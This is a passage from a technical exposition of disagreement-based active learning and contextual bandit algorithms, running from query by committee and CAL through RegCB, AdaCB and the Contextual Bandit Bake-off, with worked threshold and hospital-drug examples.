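To bisect, a learner has to know which question splits the surviving hypotheses in half. For most models the version space has a complicated shape, and nobody can calculate the size of its parts. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, estimate the split by sampling instead:

1. Draw an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space. These are the committee.
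2. Search the unlabelled inputs for one that half of the committee classifies as positive and the other half as negative.
3. Ask for its label.
4. Draw a new committee from the hypotheses that fit the enlarged data, and repeat.

A very large committee comes close to bisection, but a committee of two also does well. If an input divides the version space into shares $F$ and $1-F$, two random members disagree about it with probability $2F(1-F)$. This probability is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.02 for a split of 1 to 99, so the committee mostly skips inputs that nearly all the hypotheses label the same way. On the threshold problem, a label chosen by two members provides 0.84 bits of information on average, compared with exactly 1 bit for bisection. Shrinking the version space by a factor of a thousand takes ten labels with bisection and typically about twelve with a committee of two.

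Random labels become less useful as learning proceeds, because fewer random points fall in the stretch where the threshold could still be. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ random labels, but exponentially after $n$ committee queries. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for perceptrons, which separate two classes with a flat boundary in a space of many dimensions. Their calculation, which came from statistical physics, was approximate, but simulations agreed with it. The committee of two was hardly better than random examples at first. As the error falls, the learner also has to look through more unlabelled inputs to find one on which the two members disagree, about 100 when the error is 1 per cent and about 1,000 when it is 0.1 per cent.

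Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) turned these results into a general theorem in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. Their learner receives a stream of random unlabelled inputs, draws two hypotheses for each input, and requests the label if the two disagree. It stops after a long enough run of agreements. This stopping rule works because they assume that the true function is drawn at random from a known prior distribution. Given the labels so far, the true function is another random member of the version space, so the probability that two random members disagree equals the probability that one random member is wrong. For an error below 1 per cent with 95 per cent reliability, a learner that has used 20 labels stops after 1,028 agreements in a row.

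The theorem bounds the number of labels by

$$\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $g$ is the least information, in bits, that a query is expected to yield at any stage. The VC dimension $d$ measures the richness of the hypothesis class. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. The remaining quantity, $m_0$, bounds the number of unlabelled inputs, and it grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ for a target error of $\varepsilon$. The number of labels therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

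The proof compares the information gained from queries with the information in all the labels, queried or not. The labels of the first $m$ random inputs carry at most about $(d+1)\log_2(m/d)$ bits in total, which grows more and more slowly as $m$ increases. Each query adds at least $g$ bits on average. Because the queries can't carry more information than all the labels do, they must become rarer, and eventually the stopping rule takes effect. The theorem's constants are loose. For one threshold with a target error of 1 per cent and 95 per cent reliability, the theorem's limit is about 490 labels, although six are typically enough to reach that error.

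The argument assumes that labels are free of noise, that the prior is right, and that the learner can draw hypotheses at random from the version space. It also relies on the condition on $g$, which is the hardest assumption to check. Freund and colleagues prove that $g$ is at least 0.67 bits, in any number of dimensions, for one family of problems with flat boundaries, and they extend the result to perceptrons.

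That condition fails badly when exactly one of 1,000 points is positive and it could be any of them. Jamieson and Jain call this the needle in a haystack. Any two members of the version space disagree about exactly two points, so a committee can always find a point to query. But each answer provides only about 0.011 bits, because it will almost certainly be "negative" and rule out only one hypothesis. The worst case takes 999 labels, however the points are chosen.

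A high information gain does not guarantee accuracy either. Freund and colleagues imagine two problems with unknown thresholds, each supplying half of the inputs. In either problem, labelling the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie gives 1 bit, so a learner that chooses inputs only by information gain could use all ten of its labels on the first problem. Its error would fall from 33 per cent to about 17 and stay there, even though every label had provided the maximum of 1 bit. With five labels on each problem, the error would be about 1 per cent. Query by committee avoids this failure because it filters a random stream of inputs. Once the learner has nearly located the first threshold, two committee members rarely disagree about inputs from that problem, so almost all its queries come from the second.

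### Asking only where hypotheses differ

Disagreement-based active learning doesn't need a prior or randomly drawn hypotheses. Its simplest form is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The learner keeps the whole version space, which is the set of hypotheses consistent with the labels so far, and processes unlabelled inputs as they arrive. If all these hypotheses give an input the same label, the learner accepts it. If any two differ, the learner requests the true label and discards every hypothesis that contradicts it. If the hypothesis class contains the true labelling function and the labels are noiseless, every unanimous label is correct, so after $n$ inputs the learner has the same version space as a passive learner that received all $n$ labels.

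The learner can check whether an input is in dispute without listing all the hypotheses. It tries to fit one hypothesis that matches all the labels so far and calls the input positive, and another that matches them and calls it negative. If both attempts succeed, the input is in dispute. For classifiers with a flat boundary, each attempt is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

On the 1,000 ordered points, CAL requests a label only when a point lies closer to the threshold than every earlier point on the same side. If the points arrive in random order and the threshold is in the middle, CAL requests about 14 labels on average. That is about four more than bisection needs, but CAL can process the points in the order they arrive.

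Now suppose that the positive points form an interval, with negative points on both sides. There are 500,501 possible intervals, counting the empty one, so 19 labels would be enough if each label could rule out half of the remaining intervals. But as long as every label has come back negative, any unlabelled point could still be the only positive one, so all unlabelled points are in dispute and CAL requests every label. If the interval contains ten of the 1,000 points, a learner that takes the points in random order needs 91 labels on average to find the first positive one. If it contains only one, the average is about 500. Once the learner has found a positive point, locating each end of the interval is a threshold problem, and bisection solves both with at most 19 more labels.

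### The disagreement coefficient

In both examples the learner gains when nearly correct hypotheses differ only in a small region. The disagreement coefficient measures how small that region is. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the true one, $h^*$, on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs, and call this set the ball $B(h^*,r)$. Let $\mathrm{DIS}(B)$ be the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses in the ball disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all $r$, between the probability of that disputed region and $r$:

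$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{P\bigl(X\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*,r))\bigr)}{r}.$$

For a threshold and evenly spread inputs, the ball contains every threshold within $r$ of the true one. These thresholds disagree on an interval of length $2r$, so $\theta$ is 2.

For an interval of width $w$, if $r$ is smaller than $w$, each end can move by $r$ in either direction, so the disputed region is at most $4r$ and the ratio is at most 4. If $r$ is slightly larger than $w$, the ball also contains tiny intervals anywhere on the line, because missing the true interval entirely adds only $w$ to the error. Every input is then in dispute, and the ratio is about $1/w$. An interval that covers 1 per cent of the line has a coefficient of 100. Jamieson and Jain say the coefficient for intervals in general is infinite, since an interval can be arbitrarily narrow.

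In *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues adapt the quantity to contextual bandits. They trace it to work by Alexander in 1987 and credit Hanneke with rediscovering and naming it in work on active learning.

The coefficient enters the label bound through the size of the disputed region. Suppose that the worst surviving hypothesis has an error of $\Delta$. The whole version space then lies inside the ball of radius $\Delta$, so the disputed region has a probability of at most $\theta\Delta$. All the remaining errors lie in that region. Labelling $2\theta\ln(|H|/\delta)$ random inputs from it brings every survivor's error rate within the region down to $1/(2\theta)$, and the overall error down to $\Delta/2$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ such halvings, for a total of

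$$2\theta\,\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}\,\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

labels. The corresponding bound for passive learning is $\frac1\varepsilon\ln(|H|/\delta)$. The table applies both bounds to the two examples, for an error of 0.1 per cent and 95 per cent reliability.

| | Threshold | Interval covering 1 per cent of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement coefficient | 2 | 100 |
| Bound for passive learning | 9,900 labels | 16,100 labels |
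| Bound for CAL | 395 labels | 32,100 labels |

For the interval, the bound for CAL is higher than the one for passive learning. CAL can't use more labels than a passive learner would on the same inputs, so the higher bound only means that this analysis shows no saving. Flat boundaries fall in between. Jamieson and Jain give a coefficient of at most $\sqrt d$ for boundaries through the centre of a $d$-dimensional sphere with evenly spread data. They add that the coefficient is often very hard to calculate outside such simple cases.

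A small disagreement coefficient is enough to greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but CAL can still request labels that a more selective learner would not need. Jamieson and Jain call CAL "mellow" because it requests the label of any input if that label could refute even one hypothesis. They describe a problem from Dasgupta in which a rare kind of input allows bisection and the common kind provides very little information. To reach an error of 0.1 per cent, a learner that waits for the rare kind needs on the order of ten labels, while CAL uses about 1,000 on the common kind. However, if one input in 10,000 is of the rare kind, finding ten of them means collecting about 100,000 unlabelled inputs.

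When the whole pool is available from the start, the learner can do better by choosing how often to sample each input. Jamieson and Jain analyse a method that sets these frequencies to make the surviving hypotheses as easy as possible to tell apart. The method could choose to sample the disputed region evenly, as disagreement-based learning does, so its optimised frequencies are never worse, and on some problems it needs exponentially fewer labels.

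### Noisy labels and wrong hypothesis classes

One wrong label can ruin bisection, because it permanently rules out the true hypothesis. If each of ten answers has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 65 per cent. Asking every question seven times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of finding the right threshold to 97 per cent, but requires 70 labels. This works only if the mistakes are independent, and a radiologist who misreads a blurred scan will probably misread it the same way again.

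Robust versions of CAL drop a hypothesis only when it has made more mistakes than the best survivor by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The labels the learner asked for are enough for a fair comparison, because all the survivors agreed on the inputs it skipped, so a mistake there would count equally against each of them.

The saving now depends on $\nu$, the lowest error that any hypothesis in the class can achieve. To come within $\varepsilon$ of it, a passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to $\nu/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon$. In Jamieson and Jain's analysis, robust CAL needs a number proportional to $\theta\,(\nu^2/\varepsilon^2+\ln(1/\varepsilon))$. The next table uses $\theta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ and leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor, so its values are useful only for comparing the columns.

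| Lowest achievable error | Passive learning | Robust CAL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 |
| 1 per cent | 200 | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 1,100 | 209 |
| 30 per cent | 3,100 | 1,809 |

With a lowest error of 30 per cent, the saving shrinks to less than half of the labels, and aiming for a smaller $\varepsilon$ would barely change that. These guarantees are general, and active learning can still save many labels under some kinds of noise. One such case is when the best possible classifier is in the class and every label has the same chance of being wrong, well below one half.

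Even when every label is correct, errors can also arise because the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true function. Suppose that points 1 to 300 are negative and the rest are positive, except for a pocket of negative points from 490 to 510. No threshold fits this pattern, but the best one, which makes point 301 the first positive, gets only the 21 points in the pocket wrong, an error of 2.1 per cent. Bisection starts at point 500, which is in the pocket, and the negative label rules out every threshold before it. The remaining nine questions lead to a threshold at point 511, which matches all ten answers but misclassifies points 301 to 489, an error of 18.9 per cent. Seeking disagreement will never reveal this error, because the surviving hypotheses all agree about those 189 points. A hundred randomly chosen labels would reveal it, since this threshold would get about 19 of them wrong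 and the best one about two.

Robust CAL avoids this failure because it begins with random inputs and doesn't discard a hypothesis because of one label. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) analyses an earlier algorithm, A², under arbitrary label noise and describes a similar guarantee that A² is never significantly worse than passive learning. The disagreement coefficient determines how fast A² learns in the worst case.

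### From version spaces to neural networks

Neural networks don't meet the conditions of either approach. A large network can usually fit one more example whichever label we give it, so CAL would treat almost every input as disputed and request its label. Query by committee requires random draws from the version space, but separately trained networks tend to resemble one another. An ensemble of networks can still serve as a committee, but without query by committee's guarantee.

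Taylor and colleagues raise a broader objection. Results in active learning usually assume either a very simple hypothesis class or future inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. In their tank example, an army that learns about the classifier may disguise its tanks. Even if the learner had chosen well which pictures to label, those pictures would then no longer represent what it has to recognise.

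Practical results were uneven long before large networks became common. Hanneke's survey reports that active learning matched passive learning with fewer labels in many applications, but that the same methods brought no benefit in just as wide a range of others and sometimes did worse than random selection. Those results don't show whether the methods or the problems were at fault. Either seems possible, since no method could succeed on the needle in a haystack, while random labels would have helped with the pocket of negative points.

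One early difficulty came from letting the learner construct the examples for a person to label. Freund and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang trained a network to read handwriting, and many of the images the learner constructed contained no recognisable character. Choosing from a collection of real images prevents this, but the learner can still favour odd ones. Ensemble members may keep disagreeing about a damaged scan because it resembles nothing else in the collection, and labelling it would then improve few other predictions.

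The two threshold problems show how much less useful an outlier's label can be. Suppose the second problem supplies only 1 per cent of inputs. Halving the uncertainty about the first threshold then lowers the overall error by 16.5 percentage points, while halving it for the second lowers the error by only 0.17 points. Yet both labels provide 1 bit of information, and a committee would be equally divided over them. A learner that filters a random stream sees the rare problem about once in 100 inputs, so it wastes few labels on it. A learner that searches a whole pool for the most disputed input can pick the rare problem more often than that.

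Retraining an ensemble after every label is slow, but sending an expert the ten most disputed inputs at once produces redundant labels. On the 1,000 ordered points, the ten most disputed are points 496 to 505. Their labels will almost always be all positive or all negative, which leaves 496 possible thresholds, only slightly fewer than the first label alone would have left. Labelling ten evenly spaced points would leave 91, and choosing the ten points one at a time would leave one.

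| How the learner chooses ten labels | Thresholds left |
|---|---|
| The ten most disputed points, all at once | 496 in 99 per cent of cases |
| Ten evenly spaced points, all at once | 91 |
| The most disputed point, one at a time | 1 |

The ensemble members do disagree about each of the ten points, so the score is right for each one. But they disagree for the same reason every time, and a score computed separately for each input can't reflect this. Choosing a batch therefore also requires some measure of how much information the labels would share.

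A cold start poses the opposite problem, too little disagreement. Suppose that 1 per cent of scans show a disease and an expert starts by labelling 50 at random. There is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 shows the disease. Every member may then learn to call every scan healthy, leaving no disagreement anywhere in the collection. Yet for almost any unlabelled scan, the version space still contains a model that would call it diseased. Training for disagreement could restore some of the missing variety, but until an expert labels the first diseased scan, the members have no evidence about what the disease looks like. Finding that scan requires random sampling or a person who already knows where to look.

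The selection rule also skews the training set. Suppose the last 100 of the 1,000 points are positive. Bisection requests labels for about ten points, and four of them are positive because most of the requests fall near the threshold. This does no harm to a learner that only eliminates thresholds that contradict the labels. But a neural network trained on the same ten labels might predict positives too often, because they are four times as common in that sample as in the full set.

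Weighting can correct for this. If the learner is ten times as likely to pick a certain input as random selection would be, that input's label should count for a tenth as much in training. The correction requires every input to have some chance of selection. Weights could not have helped in the example with the pocket, because after its first question bisection had no chance of picking any of the 189 points it later misclassified. An input with a very small chance of selection gets a very large weight when the learner does pick it, and its label can then outweigh the others. Jamieson and Jain limit the weights by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

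## Which disagreements are worth resolving in a contextual bandit?

An uninformative choice wastes one label when an active learner is picking scans, but it also leaves a patient worse off when a bandit learner is picking drugs. The size of a disagreement is therefore not enough to justify exploring it in a bandit.

Suppose a hospital can give its next patient one of three drugs. The reward models that still fit the data give a range of expected rewards for each drug.

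| | Plausible rewards | Width of the range | Could it be the best drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Drug B | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Drug C | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

The models disagree most about C, but resolving that disagreement would not change which treatment this patient should get, because C's reward is at most 0.50 and B's is at least 0.75. A learner that always investigated the largest disagreement would try C anyway. If every treatment either succeeds or fails, and C succeeds a quarter of the time, it takes about 300 patients to estimate C's success rate to within 0.05. Giving those patients B instead would produce at least 150 more successes on average.

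The models disagree much less about A and B, but this disagreement affects the decision. A model that puts A at 0.70 ranks B higher, because B's reward is at least 0.75, while a model that puts A at 0.80 ranks A higher, because B's reward is at most 0.78. Trying the wrong treatment lowers the reward by at most 0.08 per patient, and settling the question improves the treatment of every similar patient who comes later.

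### Acting on the highest plausible reward

Foster, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles*, build this reasoning into an algorithm called RegCB:

1. Fit a reward model to the data so far, and keep every model in the class whose squared error is within a set tolerance of the best. These models are the version space.
2. For the new patient, find the highest and lowest rewards that any surviving model predicts for each drug.
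3. Give the drug with the highest upper bound.

In the example, RegCB gives A, which has the highest upper bound, 0.80. If A does badly and its upper bound falls below 0.78, RegCB switches to B. It never tries C on this kind of patient. A second version of the algorithm picks at random among the drugs whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound, so it would give A and B equally often.

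Optimism limits the regret on each patient, as long as the true model is still in the version space. The best drug's true reward can't exceed that drug's upper bound, which can't exceed the upper bound of the drug RegCB chose. The chosen drug's true reward is at least its own lower bound, so the regret is at most the width of the chosen drug's range, which is 0.10 for A. The regret can be large only when the models disagree widely about the chosen drug, and then the patient's outcome is evidence about that drug.

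A program can find the bounds by repeatedly refitting the model, without listing every model that survives. Suppose a drug has earned an average reward of 0.6 over 100 identical patients, and a model survives if its total squared error is at most 1 above the minimum. Predicting $f$ instead of 0.6 adds $100(f-0.6)^2$ to the error, so predictions between 0.5 and 0.7 survive. To find the upper bound, the program adds an imaginary patient with a reward of 2, which is above the maximum possible reward of 1. It refits the model with different weights on this patient until the error on the real patients has risen by exactly 1. The weight is then about 7.7, and the refitted model predicts 0.7. An imaginary reward of −1 gives the lower bound. For a convex class of models, the number of refits grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

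RegCB can still waste trials when its models disagree about the best action. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of patient, and a standard drug always gives a reward of 0.9. A risky drug gives 1 for at most one kind of patient and 0 for all the others, and nobody knows which kind that is, if any. For each kind, one surviving model predicts a reward of 1 for the risky drug, so RegCB tries the drug at least once on nearly every kind. Each failed trial loses 0.9, for a total of about 900. If RegCB finds the right kind, it gains 0.1 on one patient in 1,000, so it needs about nine million more patients to recover the loss.

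Foster and colleagues (2018) prove that both versions of RegCB can make almost as many serious mistakes as there are models in the class, in cases they call pathological. They also show that when a form of the disagreement coefficient is small, the regret of the randomised version grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the best general algorithms. For a million rounds, these quantities are about 31,600 and 1,000.

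### Rewarding policies for disagreeing

All of RegCB's guarantees assume realisability, which means that some model in the class correctly predicts every action's expected reward. If no model does, the true reward of the best drug can lie outside its range, and RegCB may rule that drug out.

*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) avoids the assumption by comparing policies directly. The algorithm estimates a policy's value from the rounds in which its own action matched the policy's recommendation, and divides each reward by the probability it had of taking that action. A success with a drug that the learner had a 0.1 chance of giving counts as ten successes. As in active learning, this weighting corrects for how the learner chose its data, but small probabilities make the estimates erratic.

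The algorithm therefore looks for a random mixture of policies that meets two conditions. The average estimated regret of the mixture must be low, and the mixture must choose each policy's actions often enough to evaluate that policy. For every policy $\pi$ in the class, the second condition is

$$\text{average of }\frac{1}{Q(\pi(x)\mid x)}\ \le\ 2K+\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}(\pi)}{100\,\mu},$$

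where $Q(a\mid x)$ is the probability of action $a$ in context $x$, $K$ is the number of actions, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}(\pi)$ is the policy's estimated regret. The average is over past contexts, and $\mu$ is a minimum probability for every action that shrinks as data accumulate.

Suppose all the patients are alike, there are three drugs, and $\mu$ has fallen to 0.0001. If always giving B has an estimated regret of 0.02, the limit is $6+2=8$, so B needs a probability of at least 1/8. If always giving C has an estimated regret of 0.5, the limit is 56, so C needs only 1/56. The learner keeps trying C, but less and less often as $\mu$ falls. The constants are so conservative that, even with only three policies, $\mu$ would take more than a billion rounds to fall to 0.0001.

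Agarwal and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$ for a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm had the same rate but needed on the order of $T^5$ calls to an optimisation program, whereas theirs needs roughly $\sqrt T$.

Online Cover is an approximation that needs less computation and keeps only a small ensemble of policies. It trains the first policy in the ordinary way. It trains each later policy on the same data, but subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss of any action that the earlier policies rarely or never choose. For each new patient, the learner chooses at random among the policies' recommendations, with some additional random exploration over all actions.

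The size of the bonus determines how many different actions the policies choose. Suppose the estimated costs are 0.24 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C, and only actions that no earlier policy chose get a bonus. The first policy chooses A. With a bonus of 0.1, B's cost falls to 0.15 and C's to 0.65, so the second policy chooses B. The third returns to A, because B no longer gets the bonus and C's cost is still higher than A's. With a bonus of 0.6, C's cost falls to 0.15, so the third policy chooses C.

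This is training for disagreement, applied to policies instead of predictions. The policies disagree because the learner needs varied data, and their disagreement doesn't measure the learner's uncertainty. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) implements a version in which an action that no earlier policy chooses gets the same bonus whether the hospital has tried it ten times or ten thousand. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) continues this approach with an algorithm that also builds its distribution step by step and combines low regret with coverage of the alternatives.

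### Exploring only where the best action is in dispute

AdaCB, which Foster and colleagues introduced in their 2020 work on disagreement, returns to reward models and realisability. It works in periods that double in length. At the start of each period it fits the best reward model and computes a version space, much as RegCB does. Then, for each patient:

1. It lists the candidate drugs, meaning those that at least one surviving model ranks first.
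2. If there is only one candidate, it gives that drug and doesn't explore.
3. If there are several, it picks one at random, with lower probabilities for drugs that the best-fitting model expects to do worse.

Overlapping ranges aren't enough to make a drug a candidate. Suppose one surviving model predicts 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the only other one predicts 0.8 and 0.7. The ranges overlap between 0.6 and 0.7, so the randomised version of RegCB would try both drugs. But both models predict a higher reward for A, so AdaCB would give only A. To find this out, AdaCB bounds the difference between the two rewards under the same model, using a similar method of refitting.

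When there are $n$ candidates and the best-fitting model predicts that drug $a$ will earn $g_a$ less than the leading candidate, AdaCB gives $a$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+\gamma g_a},$$

and gives the leading candidate the rest of the time. The number $\gamma$ controls how much the learner explores. Suppose the predictions are 0.75 for A and 0.765 for B, and $\gamma$ is 100. A then gets a probability of 0.29 and B gets 0.71. The expected loss from trying a drug is this probability times $g_a$, which is always below $1/\gamma$, however bad the drug looks.

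An earlier algorithm, SquareCB from *Beyond UCB* (2020), uses the same rule without a list of candidates. If the prediction for C is 0.25, SquareCB would give C to nearly 2 per cent of patients, while AdaCB would never give it. AdaCB's formula gives the risky drug in the haystack a probability of about 1 per cent when $\gamma$ is 100 and the best-fitting model predicts no benefit. RegCB would give the drug to the first patient of each kind.

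AdaCB also adjusts $\gamma$ to the data. In one version, it estimates the share of patients for whom the best drug is still in dispute. If that share is 4 per cent in two successive periods, $\gamma$ falls to a fifth of its usual value, and AdaCB explores more intensively on those patients. It can do this because it no longer explores on the other 96 per cent. A second version uses the size of the difference between the models' predictions of the candidates' rewards. When that difference is small on average, trying the wrong candidate loses little reward, so AdaCB chooses among the candidates with equal probability.

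The guarantee for the first version uses a gap condition, which requires the best action to beat every other action by at least $\Delta$ in every context. It also uses the disagreement coefficient, with policies in place of classifiers. Here $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is the coefficient computed only for policies that may differ from the best one on a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more of contexts. For $A$ actions and a finite class $F$ of reward models, expected regret is at most of the order

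$$\min_{\varepsilon}\ \max\Bigl\{\varepsilon\Delta T,\ \frac{\theta(\varepsilon)\,A\log|F|}{\Delta}\Bigr\},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of settling for a policy that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts when each mistake costs $\Delta$. The second is the price of the exploration needed to find such a policy. AdaCB doesn't have to know $\Delta$ or $\theta$ in advance. Without any gap, its regret is still at most of the order $\sqrt{AT\log|F|}$, which is the best possible rate in the worst case.

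For example, suppose there are 1,001 models and the better of two drugs depends on whether a patient's age is above some threshold, so $\theta$ is 2. The table gives the smaller of the two bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Patients | No gap | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 370 | 370 | 280 |
| 1 million | 3,700 | 2,800 | 280 |
| 100 million | 37,000 | 2,800 | 280 |

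When there is a clear gap between two drugs, regret almost stops growing once the learner has identified the better drug for each patient. When the drugs are nearly equal, the learner takes far longer to tell them apart, and the gap lowers the regret bound only after a great many patients.

A gap alone isn't enough, because the disagreement coefficient can still be large. In the haystack example, the two drugs differ by at least 0.1 for every patient, but if the risky drug works for nobody, the coefficient is 1,000. This is because there are policies that each differ from the best one on only a thousandth of patients, but together differ from it on all of them. Foster and colleagues prove that for some classes of models, no algorithm can improve on AdaCB's bound by more than logarithmic factors, though this doesn't rule out better results for other classes.

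The coefficient treats disagreement as all or nothing. A patient counts the same whether one plausible policy in a thousand disagrees with the rest or the policies split evenly, and regardless of how much the choice matters. AdaCB's second version partly corrects this with a coefficient that counts only differences in predicted reward above a given size. For linear reward models with $d$ features, this second coefficient is at most $d$ for any distribution of contexts, whereas the all-or-nothing coefficient can be very large.

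Mohanty's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Beyond Disagreement-Based Learning for Contextual Bandits*, instead uses linear programming to divide the disputed region by degree of disagreement, and derives better regret bounds than pure disagreement gives. The method assumes realisability and needs to see the contexts in advance, which might be possible for a hospital with a waiting list but not for an emergency department.

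### The Contextual Bandit Bake-off

Bietti and colleagues compared practical versions of these algorithms on 525 datasets with one correct label per example, five with several correct labels and three with graded losses. They turned each dataset into a bandit problem by treating an example's features as the context and the possible labels as the actions. In the simplest datasets, the correct label had a loss of 0 and every other label had a loss of 1. The learner received only the loss of the label it chose. They measured performance as the average loss over the whole run, so mistakes made while exploring counted in full.

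All the learners used linear models and updated them after each example instead of refitting from scratch. The greedy learner always took the action with the lowest predicted cost. The ε-greedy learner usually did the same but occasionally picked an action at random. The researchers also included an ensemble of policies trained on resampled data, and Cover-NU, a variant of Online Cover that only takes actions recommended by at least one of its policies.

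RegCB came first overall, the greedy learner was a close second, and Cover-NU was third. This order depended on how the researchers chose the settings and which losses they assigned to right and wrong answers. The next table shows, for each rival, the number of datasets on which RegCB did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse. "Fixed" means that the researchers used other datasets to choose every setting except the learning rate, and "tuned" means that they chose the best settings for each dataset. The losses for a right and a wrong answer were either −1 and 0, or 0 and 1.

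| Settings and costs | RegCB against greedy | RegCB against Cover-NU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, −1 and 0 (330 datasets) | 7 | 26 |
| Fixed, 0 and 1 (330 datasets) | 64 | 45 |
| Tuned, −1 and 0 (530 datasets) | 30 | −37 |
| Tuned, 0 and 1 (530 datasets) | 124 | −11 |

The greedy learner was close behind only in the first row. Subtracting 1 from every cost doesn't change which action is best, but it does change how actions the learner has hardly tried compare with the others. If its predictions start near 0, it predicts the lowest possible cost for untried actions when costs are 0 and 1, and the highest when they are −1 and 0. Bietti and colleagues generally recommend using −1 and 0 because early answers are often wrong, so a high cost is a good first guess. Cover-NU won when they tuned every method on every dataset, but it also had the most settings to tune, and a hospital can't treat the same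 patients again to find the best settings.

Many of the datasets hardly tested exploration. Of the 525 with one correct label, 404 had only two actions. With two possible labels, learning whether one is correct reveals whether the other is, so there is little to gain from trying both, although this fact was not built into the learners. On the 36 held-out datasets with at least ten actions, RegCB, greedy and Cover-NU were within a few wins of one another. On the 13 large datasets that were easiest to predict, greedy was slightly ahead of RegCB and well ahead of Cover-NU.

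Bietti and colleagues also tried restricting ε-greedy's random choices to actions that could still be the best. This often improved its results, but other methods usually still did better. The researchers conclude that algorithms designed for the worst case tend to explore too much on ordinary problems.

### When varied contexts do the exploring

A greedy learner can gather varied data without deliberate exploration, because it chooses different drugs for different patients. Suppose severity $x$ runs from 0 to 1, drug A earns $0.3+0.4x$, and drug B earns $0.7-0.4x$, so A is better when severity is above 0.5. If the learner's early estimates wrongly put the boundary at 0.7, it gives B below 0.7 and A above it, so it keeps collecting data on both drugs. Because A's reward is linear in severity, the patients above 0.7 are enough to learn A's reward for everyone else. The estimated boundary moves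 towards 0.5, even though the learner always gives the drug it estimates to be better.

Bietti and colleagues cite proofs by Bastani and colleagues and by Kannan and colleagues that a greedy learner can have low regret when contexts are diverse enough. Under suitable assumptions, every action keeps some chance of being selected. Bietti and colleagues suggest that noise in the updates and random choices between tied actions may also have helped the greedy learner in their experiments.

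Without that variety, a greedy learner can get stuck on the worse drug. Suppose all the patients are alike, and A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. The learner tries each drug once and then always gives the one with the higher average. There is a 12 per cent chance that A fails and B succeeds on these first trials. A's average is then 0 and B's will always be above 0, so the learner never tries A again. It loses an average of 0.2 successes per patient, or about 2,000 over 10,000 patients. RegCB would eventually return to A because A's upper bound would still be high after a single failure.

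Variety also helps only if what the learner finds out from some patients applies to others. If A's reward didn't follow a straight line, results from severe cases could mislead the learner about mild ones. In the haystack, results from one kind of patient are evidence only about that kind, so a greedy learner that expects the risky drug to fail will never discover the exception. For millions of patients, the greedy learner still loses less reward than RegCB does by searching.

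A learner that doesn't randomise also leaves poor records for evaluating a different policy later. Greedy learners and the optimistic version of RegCB give no probability to the actions they reject, so there are no outcomes for those actions to reweight. Bietti and colleagues found that records from ε-greedy gave much better estimates of a policy that chooses at random, even though ε-greedy performed worse while collecting them.

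### A later comparison

In 2020, Foster and colleagues repeated a simpler form of the Bake-off on 516 of its datasets and added AdaCB and SquareCB. They chose the best settings for each algorithm on each dataset. The table gives AdaCB's significant wins minus significant losses.

| AdaCB against | Three or more actions | All 516 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 64 | 114 |
| SquareCB | 23 | 44 |
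| Online Cover | 27 | −3 |
| RegCB | 21 | −20 |

AdaCB beat every other algorithm on the problems with three or more actions, while RegCB remained the best overall. The tested program used a fixed schedule for the learning rate $\gamma$ instead of the theorem's rule, which adapts $\gamma$ to the amount of disagreement, and it only approximated the list of candidate actions. The results therefore don't test AdaCB's adaptive exploration.

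The comparison with SquareCB comes closest to isolating the benefit of ignoring irrelevant disagreements. Both programs used the same formula for their probabilities, but only AdaCB first removed actions that no plausible model ranked best. AdaCB did better, as we would expect from the three-drug example. But it was tuned over 36 combinations of these settings on each dataset, compared with 12 for SquareCB, so some of its lead may come from the extra tuning.

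## Can a bandit learner explore by following one member at a time?

RegCB and AdaCB have to work out which actions could be best under at least one model that still fits the data. Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, needs only one model at a time. In each round, the learner draws a model at random from the posterior distribution, which combines a prior belief about the models with the data so far. It then takes the action that would be best if that model were true and observes the reward.

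In the hospital example, the plausible rewards for the three drugs are 0.70 to 0.80 for A, 0.75 to 0.78 for B and at most 0.50 for C. If the rewards are independent and all values in each range are equally likely, A has a 35 per cent chance of being the best drug and B has a 65 per cent chance. Thompson sampling chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Until new results change the ranges, it therefore gives A to 35 per cent of patients, B to 65 per cent and C to none.

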